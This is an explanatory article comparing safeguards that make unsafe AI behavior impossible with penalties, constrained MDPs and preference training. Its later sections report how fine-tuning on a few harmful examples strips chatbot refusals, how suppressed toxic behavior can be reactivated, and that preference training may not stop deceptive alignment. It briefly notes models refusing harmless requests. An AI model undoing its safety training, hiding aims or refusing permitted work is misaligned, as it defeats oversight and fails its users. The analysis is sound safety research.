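# Making Unsafe AI Behavior Impossible or Penalizing It: How the Two Kinds of Design Compare

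## What it means to make a behavior impossible

Designers can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous in two broad ways. They can try to make the behavior impossible by blocking the action, erasing the information it depends on, or keeping the relevant knowledge out of the system's training. Or they can leave the behavior possible and train the system to avoid it by penalizing it. Robots, game-playing programs and chatbots contain safeguards of both kinds, often side by side. No safeguard makes a behavior impossible under every conceivable circumstance, though, because somebody can always rewrite the program.

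Suppose a hospital delivery robot has to stay out of the operating theater. It moves by choosing from a list of commands: go to the ward, go to the pharmacy, go to the theater, go to the charging dock. One designer subtracts ten points from the robot's score every time it enters the theater. Another removes "go to the theater" from the list. After some weeks of training, the two robots may behave identically. They may start to behave differently if a delivery worth fifty points is waiting in the theater, which outweighs the ten-point penalty, or if a software update restores the full list of commands.

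### The basic vocabulary

Both robots were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns to make choices by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some state (where the robot is, what it carries, how much charge it has left), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number the agent is trained to increase. A penalty reduces that number. The agent picks each action using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network.

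The standard mathematical framework for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the agent's goal as maximizing the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, summed to the end of the episode. Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

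Their worked example shows how deleting an action affects such a policy. The network gives each of four actions a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Four equal scores of 1.0 give each action a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid the third action, the usual technique, masking, replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, with the third exactly zero for all practical purposes.

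A penalty changes the same scores more slowly. If the agent tries the third action once, gets a reward of −1 and takes a training step of size one, the probability of that action drops from 25 percent to about 11. More penalties lower the probability further, but it never reaches zero, because softmax gives every action with a finite score a positive probability.

Masking, by contrast, keeps the agent from learning anything about the forbidden action. The masked action's share of each training update is zero, so in this toy policy its score stays the same while the others change. Suppose the agent picks the first action, earns one point, and takes the same-sized step, and then someone removes the mask. The forbidden action now has a probability of about 23 percent, compared with 16 percent for each of the two permitted actions that the agent did not pick.

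Language models roughly fit the same framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the neural network. When developers connect the model to tools, so that it can run code or send email, the tool calls are actions too. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. Then they fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset, such as good answers or human judgments about which of two answers is better. Fine-tuning is how a chatbot learns to be polite and to refuse some requests.

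### A maxim from programming

Programmers use the slogan "make illegal states unrepresentable" for ruling errors out instead of watching for them. Yaron Minsky, of the trading firm Jane Street, coined it. It appears to have been first written down in Jane Street's blog post *Effective ML* (April 22, 2010), which lists it without explanation among bullet points from a guest lecture. (ML here is a family of programming languages, not machine learning.) Computer Things' *Making Illegal States Unrepresentable* (2020) explains that a programmer should structure the program so that the bad thing "is not even a sensible construct" in it.

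Jane Street's *Effective ML Revisited* (March 2011) gives an example. A program keeps a record of a network connection, which is connecting, connected or disconnected. The old version of the record has a field for the status and optional fields for nearly everything else: the session ID, the time and number of the last ping, and the time of disconnection. A programmer could mistakenly record a disconnected connection with a live session, or a ping with a time but no number. The new version has a separate set of fields for each status. A disconnected connection has no field for a session ID, a connected one requires it, and the time and number of a ping must be recorded together or not at all. The compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects any code that tries to create the bad combinations.

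Dodds (2018), in *Make Impossible States Impossible*, reproduces a tweet in which Minsky accepts credit for the phrase but adds that "the idea is of course much older." The idea is attractive because it covers every case. Minsky (2026), in *Formal methods and the future of programming*, contrasts it with testing. Tests reach only some of the situations a program may meet, while a type system that prevents one class of bug eliminates the whole class. A footnote qualifies this slightly, because the language has escape hatches, such as the function Obj.magic, that let a programmer work around the types. The guarantee is close to universal only once people track and ban those exceptions.

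Another difficulty, which a separate issue of Computer Things points out, is that a system with outside input can end up in a state its designers did not want, and must then be able to detect that state to get out of it. For example, even if the designer removes the hospital robot's "go to the theater" command, the robot can still end up in the theater if a porter pushes it through the door or a wheel slips. If the designer had also erased the theater from the robot's map because the robot has no business there, the robot could not work out where it was or how to leave.

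Sometimes people want an unwanted state to remain possible. Airlines could make overbooking impossible, as the same piece notes, but choose not to because they expect some passengers not to turn up. A hospital might want its robot to enter the operating theater on the one night when nobody else can bring the blood. For better or worse, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but it can't make a robot carry out a command that has been deleted.

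### Four questions to ask of an impossibility claim

An impossibility claim is a claim that a system cannot produce some behavior. It is too vague to test until we answer four questions about it, and the answers are fairly clear for the robot without the theater command.

| Question | Possible answers | The robot without the command |
|---|---|---|
| What does the claim rule out? | An action; a read-out (recovering a concept from the model's internal state); an output; a piece of knowledge | Issuing one command |
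| Where does the restriction sit? | Outside the model; in its representations; in its weights; in its training data | Outside the policy, in the list of commands |
| Which changes does it cover? | New inputs; new environments; new weights | New inputs and new weights, so long as the list stays the same; not a new floor plan |
| How strongly does it hold? | Always; with high probability; on average | Always, for the command; no guarantee about the robot's position |

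The floor plan matters because the effect of a command depends on the building's layout. If the hospital moves the pharmacy and the shortest way there now leads through the theater, "go to the pharmacy" sends the robot into the theater, just as the deleted command used to. The penalized robot needs no table because its design doesn't claim to make entering the theater impossible. If a delivery is worth fifty points and the penalty for entering is ten, the robot still gains forty points by going in.

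A claim that a design makes a behavior impossible often rules out less than it seems to. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game experiments, the mask restricted which unit the agent could select and which it could attack. The agent could still issue an invalid order by choosing a wrong setting for the action, as the paper states.

Who can remove a restriction depends on where it sits. A company can filter a chatbot's answers on its own website, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights have been published, can run it without the filter. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, nonetheless favors a boundary outside the model where actions are checked, for systems that take them. It argues that training cannot make a model respect the user's intent or the authority the user has granted, because neither is in the model's input. This argument is weaker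 when developers write the permissions into the prompt, though the model may still fail to follow them.

One change that a claim of impossibility may or may not cover is removing the restriction, which some experiments have tested. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game, some with a mask that blocked invalid commands and some with a penalty for them. With the mask, agents reached an average return of 40 on every size of map. With a penalty, they matched that only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was 0.01 points. A penalty of 1 point discouraged exploration, and agents earned nothing on that map. On the three larger maps, no penalty setting produced an average return above 1. When Huang and Ontañón then switched off the mask, the return of the agents trained with it fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they made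 about 150 invalid selections in a game of at most 200 steps.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in scores when the mask was removed in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration with 43 actions. The paper counts unsafe actions, such as walking into lava, as invalid. Agents trained with a perfect mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it. Agents trained and tested without a mask scored 43.9.

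This happened because the masked agents' networks represented states where an action was valid much like states where it was not. Internal activity in the two kinds of state correlated at roughly 0.8 or more, since training had never required the networks to tell them apart. When the researchers also trained agents to predict which actions are valid, the agents scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 when their own predictions replaced it.

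In most of these cases an invalid command only wasted a turn, so the scores measure competence, not danger. Still, they suggest that a robot that has only worked with the shortened list may handle the full list worse than one that was never limited to the shortened list.

If the chance of entering the theater is one in ten thousand per trip, a robot that makes a thousand trips a day will get in about once every ten days. A claim about the average is even weaker than one about each trip, because an average of one entry every ten days allows fifty entries on a single day if there are none on the other 499 days.

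### Why the evidence is lopsided

If the robot issues the theater command even once, the claim that it cannot do so is false. A clean record proves much less. If n independent trips pass without incident, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance p of an incident on each trip is below roughly 3/n, the value at which the probability of n clean trips in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5 percent. After three thousand clean trips, that limit is about one in a thousand. The limit applies only to trips like those in the test, and someone trying to get the robot into the theater will not pick trips at random. A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed with a particular method and budget, so a better attacker may still succeed.

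A proof does better because it covers every case at once, but it holds only under its assumptions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) illustrates this with lean-zip, a file-compression tool with a machine-checked proof, written in the language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The blogger removed the proofs so that the AI agent attacking the program would not realize the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent used 16 fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to other software until something breaks, for a total of 105.8 million runs.

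They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it. One was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on and that every Lean proof assumes is correct. The proofs also depend on the proof checker being correct. Lean's release notes for a July update describe a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get the checker to accept any statement, including a false one (Lean, 2026).

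For AI agents that can run code, there is also a theoretical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a program that does the same thing as a given dangerous one. The proof constructs an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs the dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, which no algorithm can do for all programs (the halting problem). Restricting an agent to a list of approved tools does not help if the list includes an interpreter, a tool that runs other programs, because the agent can then give it the dangerous program as data.

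Real agents have finite memory and time, and Franco and Gershenson show that a computer can answer the question under such limits. But finding the answer can take far too long, because the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

The theorem is about methods that must work for every agent. It also implies that any certification method that never passes an unsafe agent will fail to pass some safe ones. It does not rule out a proof about one particular agent. The hospital robot is an easy case because it has only three commands left, none of them an interpreter, and a person can check them by reading the list.

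### Suppression, removal and the case for hard limits

A language model that does not explain how to make a nerve agent may lack that knowledge, or it may have the knowledge in its weights and not produce it. Suppressing a capability leaves it in the model but hidden, unlike removing it. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases, so researchers often test for the difference by fine-tuning the model a little. If the capability returns after a handful of examples, it was probably suppressed rather than removed.

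Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, sort existing techniques by whether they suppress a capability or remove it. Input and output filters only suppress, by design, as does steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs but leaves the weights alone. Training on human preferences has mostly turned out to suppress as well. Filtering the pretraining data and unlearning, which tries to make a finished model lose particular material, may remove capabilities, though the paper cites evidence that unlearning leaves traces from which the knowledge can come back. The paper lists certifying that a capability is absent, rather than just not showing up, as an open problem. By this standard, the robot's missing command is suppression, however strict, because the motors can still carry the robot through the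 door.

Siddiqui and colleagues mainly argue that alignment and capability control have different goals. Alignment, in their usage, means getting a model to follow human intentions and values. That depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control is the attempt to set limits that hold in any context. For example, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal should be unavailable whatever purpose the user states. Developers who treat such limits as a by-product of alignment will tend to look for them only in the later stages of training, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues want them in the training data, the weights and the software around the model, all at once.

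They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss people blame on alignment, and point to models that refuse harmless requests. They offer no measurement that separates the two causes.

They consider the objection that a fully aligned model would control its own harmful capabilities, making separate limits redundant. They answer that alignment relies on context, which the attacker can write, so the model needs a backstop for when its judgment fails. This answer is convincing for the alignment methods developers have now. It doesn't apply to a hypothetical, perfectly aligned model, which would recognize a disguised request, so the disagreement depends on how close to perfect people expect alignment to get.

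The other objection is that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is so spread out and interconnected that nobody can cut out the hazardous part without damaging general reasoning. For example, vaccines and biological weapons draw on the same virology. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult, and that it may not hold against an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights and training data. They reply that making a capability harder to extract is still worthwhile because most attackers have limited resources.

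This seems right as security advice, but it is much weaker than the paper's starting definition, under which nobody can elicit the capability in either ordinary or hostile use. A claim that extraction takes more resources than most attackers have needs to specify how much it takes, in training examples, computing time or skill. Otherwise readers can't tell which attackers the defense stops.

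## Penalties and what they leave in place

The hospital robot is a convenient example for calculating whether a penalty is large enough to deter an unsafe action.

Suppose the robot has two ways to reach the ward. The long corridor earns 10 points a trip, and a shortcut through the waiting room earns 12. If the designer subtracts points each time the robot takes the shortcut, any penalty above 2 makes the corridor the better choice.

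Now suppose that the shortcut is usually harmless, but on one trip in 1,000 the robot knocks somebody over, and the designer penalizes only the collisions. A penalty of P points per collision lowers the shortcut's average return to 12 − P/1,000, which is below 10 only if P exceeds 2,000. If the hospital later decides that speed matters more and the shortcut starts to earn 15, the penalty has to exceed 5,000, so a penalty of 3,000, which was enough before, no longer deters the robot.

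The designer could instead penalize the shortcut itself by a little over 2 points, about a thousandth of the collision penalty, but would have to know beforehand that the shortcut is the dangerous part. Penalizing collisions doesn't require that knowledge, but the robot rarely receives the penalty. If it tries the shortcut 100 times, there is a 90 percent chance that it hits nobody, in which case all its experience so far will favor the shortcut.

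### When a finite penalty is enough

In *SARC*, a proposal for building regulatory rules into the software around AI agents, Besanson (2026) uses a similar example to argue that finite penalties can't in general replace hard rules. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action earns a reward of G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it breaks a rule and incurs a penalty of M. Its expected return is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is above zero whenever ε < G/(G + M). So for any finite M, the risky action has the higher expected return if ε is small enough.

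The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on choosing M before ε. If the designer already knows ε, or a lower bound on it, the same inequality shows that any M above G(1 − ε)/ε works. With G = 2 and ε = 1/1,000, that threshold is 1,998. (The robot needed 2,000 because it keeps its 12 points even on a trip with a collision.) Besanson concedes that the example is a recurring pattern and not a general theorem.

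The paper's alternative is a separate limit of zero on the probability of a violation, which excludes the risky action however large its reward. An agent that has to learn the probability from experience will struggle with that limit too, since a violation that happens once in a million tries looks much like one that never happens. Taken literally, a limit of zero might also rule out the long corridor, where the robot presumably bumps into someone occasionally.

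Other researchers have worked out when a sufficient finite penalty must exist. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that one always does in systems without randomness, provided that rewards are bounded and that failure follows within a bounded time once it has become unavoidable. (A robot rolling toward a staircase too fast to brake has not failed yet, but it will.)

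*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a version of the argument that is short enough to write out. Let every reward lie between r_min and r_max. Let any unsafe action lead to failure within H steps, after which the agent receives −C at every step forever. The unsafe path is most tempting if it pays r_max until the failure, and the safe path is least tempting if it pays only r_min forever. With a discount factor of γ, the safe path still wins if

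C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 10 and 12, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and failure 50 steps away, the penalty C has to exceed about 376. If failure is 100 steps away, C has to exceed about 75,000, because discounting shrinks distant penalties just as it shrinks distant rewards. Massiani and colleagues also find that the required penalty grows exponentially with the distance to failure, and they warn that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large one.

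Randomness brings back the problem in the *SARC* example unless the probability of harm has a lower bound above zero. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an agent that can ask a human overseer for help, assumes such a bound. If every unsafe policy has at least a probability η of committing a violation, a penalty above c/((1 − γ)η) is enough to deter them, where c is the combined cost per step of asking and overseeing and γ is the discount factor. For c = 2, γ = 0.99 and η = 1/1,000, the threshold is 200,000. Softmax policies don't satisfy the assumption, because they can give an unsafe action an arbitrarily small probability.

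In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) aim for a weaker goal, a policy that makes disaster as unlikely as the environment allows. They prove that the agent will learn such a policy if the reward for an unsafe ending is below (r_min − r_max) × D/K. D is the longest the agent can expect to take to reach any ending. K (C in the paper) measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It ranges from 1 in a fully predictable environment down toward 0 in one where the agent's choices hardly matter. With rewards between −1 and 1 and D = 20, the penalty has to exceed 40 if K is 1, and 400 if K is 0.1.

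Designers can rarely compute D or K, so the *ROSARL* algorithm estimates the penalty from the returns the agent has learned to predict. But a formula of this kind helps only if the rewards have known limits, as they do for a robot with a fixed list of deliveries but may not for an agent that trades on a market.

### Why an enormous penalty is not a safe default

In theory, a designer who doesn't know how large a penalty needs to be can choose a very large one. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a penalty above the threshold does no harm however large it is, because the best policy never incurs it, but an agent that is still learning does incur it.

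With a collision penalty of 3,000, the shortcut earns an average of 9 points, one less than the corridor. But a single trip earns either 12 points or −2,988, so the standard deviation is about 95. The robot would need about 36,000 trips on the shortcut, with some 36 collisions, before the one-point difference was two standard errors from zero. A penalty of 20,000 cuts this to about 5,000 trips because it widens the gap between the routes.

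With a large penalty, each collision produces an update to the neural network far larger than the ordinary ones. The same weights govern the rest of the robot's behavior, so the update disturbs that too. *CSPO* (2026) lists noisier updates and overly cautious behavior among the effects of large penalties, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) warns of numerical instability when a network has to estimate the value of each state. In a small grid world with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning.

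*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) encounters the same trade-off in trying to make a language model answer a question only if it is likely enough to be right. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the chance of being right is q, answering scores q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the model should answer when q is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold at 50 percent, 9 sets it at 90 percent and 99 sets it at 99 percent, but no finite penalty raises it to 100 percent.

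Earlier researchers tried to let users set, in the prompt, how confident the model must be before it answers, but the model behaved the same whatever the user asked for. Later researchers attribute this to a common training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the right ones score 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 99. The division cancels the penalty's size in any group with only two distinct rewards, and few groups had more than two.

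Without the division, the penalty's size mattered again, but the questions with the highest bars could then dominate the updates. To prevent this, the researchers gradually shrank all the rewards for those questions during training, which did not change the bar. A model with 4 billion parameters trained in this way declined about 19 percent of questions when the prompt set the bar at 10 percent, and about 49 percent when it set the bar at 90. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to about 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent requested. The shortfall was largest on tests of factual recall.

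### Preference training as a penalty

Most chatbots owe at least some of their good behavior to preference training, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer and lowers the probability of the others. One widely used method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Developers collect prompts with two answers each, one preferred and one rejected, and compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let P be the preferred answer's new probability divided by its old one, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Training then reduces the loss

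−log σ(β log P − β log N),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that scales the comparison. At the start P and N are both 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, a β of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.63. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but as with any softmax policy, the rejected answer's probability never reaches zero.

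In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small and old model even then. They first trained a simple classifier on comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, to find the direction in the model's internal activity associated with toxic text. They used this direction to find sets of weights, which they call toxic vectors, that promote insults and swear words when activated. Then they applied DPO using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations.

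After DPO training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The training left the toxic vectors, and almost everything else in the network, practically unchanged. Many tiny shifts across the layers added up to an offset that kept the model's internal activity out of the regions that switch those vectors on. Lee and colleagues could switch the vectors on again and bring back the toxic behavior. They also lowered the original model's score to 0.245, most of the way to DPO's result, without any preference training, by subtracting the toxic direction from the last layer as the model ran.

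### The wrapper finding

A few months earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in general. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they argued that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability and leaves the ability in place.

Their main experiment used small networks that had learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned the networks to count the letter b, using strings that often had exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the old skill, and the new skill got worse as the old one returned.

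They also fine-tuned the networks in reverse, to count a's again. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps when the original training had included plenty of b's. It took about 3,000 steps when the training had included hardly any b's, which is not dramatically faster than the 4,500 steps for a comparison network that had started out counting b's.

The same team trained language models to write simple children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. The most effective recipes cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent. After one of these recipes, 30 steps of retraining on twists raised the share to 56 percent, and 300 steps raised it to 69 percent. A control model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12 percent, but it reached only 31 and 44 percent at the same points. It had caught up by 3,000 steps. The old ability clearly gave the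 fine-tuned model a head start, though these models were small and simple. In some of the counting experiments, larger updates during fine-tuning also changed the networks' workings more, so how superficial the change is depends partly on how hard the developer trains.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the safety training of two chatbots in public use, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' own policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that contained nothing overtly toxic but taught the model to put obedience first worked about as well.

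Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets of helpful instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may pull against harmlessness. Either could happen because their fine-tuning formula scores the model only on the probability it gives to the new target answers and does not reward it for continuing to refuse.

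All of these models are old now, but researchers have mostly kept the conclusion. Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) still classify preference training mainly as suppression. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, says that preference training is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. The survey cites work from 2024 for this claim.

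*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) examines whether trained-in behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. In older versions of Anthropic's model Claude, practice in advising people about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misconduct on one test built from fictional dilemmas. Documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases resembling the test improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits. So what a model learns from preference training or similar methods needn't be narrow, and the choice of training material matters a great deal. These results are about new situations, though, and further fine-tuning of the kind Qi and colleagues tried is a different threat.

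### Does a penalized behavior return when incentives change?

Critics of penalties often argue that the unwanted behavior will return as soon as it becomes advantageous again. This argument depends on several premises, some much easier to defend than others.

The first claim is that penalizing a behavior leaves the ability to produce it intact. The experiments on toxicity and plot twists support this, at least for moderate amounts of fine-tuning. Heavier training might gradually remove an unused ability, but a designer who only penalizes a behavior has no particular reason to expect that.

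The argument's weakest point is that it also assumes the system will do whatever earns the most reward. A trained policy doesn't look up its reward before each action. If the robot's weights no longer change, it will go on using the corridor after the hospital raises the shortcut's value to 15, because the new value doesn't alter its network. It would start to favor the shortcut only if training resumed with the new rewards, or if it planned its trips by calculating the reward for each route. Language-model agents fall between a fixed policy and a planner. A prompt can state that a deadline is critical, and a model that has learned to weigh drawbacks against benefits may then weigh them differently.

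Another premise is that rewards will change while the penalty stays fixed. *Viability of Future Actions* gives an example from training. Its agents receive a bonus for varied behavior, and as the designer increases that bonus, it eventually outweighs any fixed penalty. A designer who expects this can raise the penalty to match, and some algorithms adjust it automatically. Whoever fine-tunes a chatbot has usually left the penalty out, so no reward has to outweigh it.

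If the premises hold, a large enough reward will make the behavior worthwhile again despite the penalty. Defenders of penalties can rightly reply that somebody can always undo a block too, by restoring the deleted command, but that person is making a decision about the safeguard and will probably notice. The hospital managers who raised the shortcut's value to 15 were thinking about delivery times and didn't touch anything that looked like a safety setting.

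### What penalties do better

A designer has to describe a behavior in advance to block it. Nobody can list every wrong answer a language model might give, so a designer can't block them all. A penalty only requires a person or program to recognize a wrong answer after the model has given it. Preference training requires even less, because the people who compare two answers don't have to define what makes one worse.

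Penalties can also depend on context. The same facts about a poison may help a doctor treat a patient or help a poisoner choose a dose, and a model without those facts can help neither. Training can reward a model for giving the facts to the doctor and penalize it for giving them to the poisoner. This works only as well as the model can tell the two apart, and the poisoner can claim to be a doctor. That risk may be acceptable for most dual-use knowledge, but Siddiqui and colleagues' case for limits that ignore context seems stronger for the most dangerous kinds.

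Another advantage of penalties is that they can vary in size. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less bad than hitting a baby and suggest scaling the penalty accordingly, although their method so far treats every unsafe outcome as equally bad.

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues use a graded penalty to warn a robot before it hits anything. When the robot is near an obstacle, their program samples positions around it and counts those where the current policy would choose the dangerous move. If the policy would drive forward in 40 of 100 sampled positions, the penalty is 0.4. They report fewer visits to unsafe states than with standard safe-learning methods. Engineers still must list some dangerous combinations of position and action by hand, but the program adds a new one whenever the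 robot has an accident they didn't foresee.

However, a penalty is a poor way to express a tolerated amount of risk. Suppose the hospital would accept the robot taking the original 12-point shortcut on one trip in five. The best policy takes the shortcut on every trip if the collision penalty is below 2,000 and never takes it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 2,000, any mixture of the two routes is equally good, including one that uses the shortcut on every trip. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that a penalty alone can't be relied on to keep an agent within a risk limit above zero.

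## Constrained MDPs: a limit on average cost

A hospital that accepts the shortcut on one trip in five can give the robot that limit directly, instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. Suppose each use of the shortcut has a cost of 1, counted separately from the reward, and the average cost per trip can be at most 0.2. The robot must then maximize its reward within that limit.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. Eitan Altman laid out the theory in a 1999 book, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form. Every action has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

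E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value, an average over everything random in the environment and the policy, and γ is the discount factor. Designers can add further costs, each with its own budget.

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a cost of 1 when the agent breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, so the designer only needs a way to detect violations. Because a violation also ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of failure, discounted over time. A budget of 0.01 therefore limits the chance of failure to roughly 1 percent. The limit is approximate because later failures count for less. With γ at 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts for 0.37, so if all the failures came that late, the true chance could be nearly 3 percent.

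### One risky action in ten

Now take an agent that makes one choice at a time. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, the risky action has a reward of 20 and a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 10 + 10p and its average cost is p. The highest average reward within the limit is therefore 11, at p = 0.1.

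So the constraint permits the risky action, and an optimal policy takes it one time in ten because taking it less often would lose reward. The hospital may accept that if the cost stands for a scrape along a wall, but if it stands for an injured patient, the designer probably wanted a different kind of limit.

The best policy here must also be random. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that picks one action in each state, but in this example always choosing the safe action doesn't use the full budget, and always choosing the risky one exceeds it tenfold. When there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best mixture of actions. It treats the frequency of each action in each state as an unknown, so that the reward and the cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Most robots and games have too many states and actions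 for this method.

### The multiplier as an adjustable penalty

For larger problems, the usual approach turns the constraint back into a penalty. The Lagrangian method subtracts λ(cost − d) from the reward, where λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier. With λ fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc, because λd is the same for every policy. The agent improves its policy under the current λ, and the algorithm then measures the average cost and changes the multiplier to

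max(0, λ + α(cost − d)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, so the algorithm adjusts the penalty that the designer would otherwise have had to guess.

In the example, let λ start at 0 and α be 1, and let the agent find the best policy in every round. The risky action is worth 20 − λ and the safe one 10, so the agent always takes the risky action for the first 12 rounds. Each of these rounds puts it 0.9 over budget and raises λ by 0.9, until λ reaches 10.8. The safe action is now better, so the agent switches to it and comes in 0.1 under budget, and λ falls by 0.1 a round until the risky action is better again. From then on, the agent takes the risky action throughout one round in every ten and the safe action in the rest.

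The long-run average is correct even though the policy in every round is wrong. As with the collision penalty for the shortcut, the preferred policy switches at a single value, here a multiplier of 10. Every mixture ties at that value, so no fixed penalty singles out the one-in-ten policy. A designer who stops the algorithm and keeps the latest policy gets either ten times the permitted cost or none of the extra reward.

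Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third location. Flipping a coin between the two moves available at each step is optimal, but the only multipliers under which the agent could choose this policy make all three places equally rewarding, so every other policy earns the same reward.

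Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The agent learns a good policy for every value of the multiplier. During use, the multiplier rises whenever the agent falls behind on its requirement for a region, which switches the agent to a policy that goes there. They prove that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions and depends on the multiplier continuing to update.

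Neural networks add a delay because they can't switch immediately to the best policy when the multiplier changes. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy and multiplier together, the policy switched about 8,000 runs after the multiplier had passed the switching point. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a resulting cycle in which the policy violates the constraint while the penalty is too small, then becomes too cautious after the penalty overshoots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the basic multiplier update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. One fix it describes also reacts to the current error and to how fast that error is changing.

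### What the duality result guarantees

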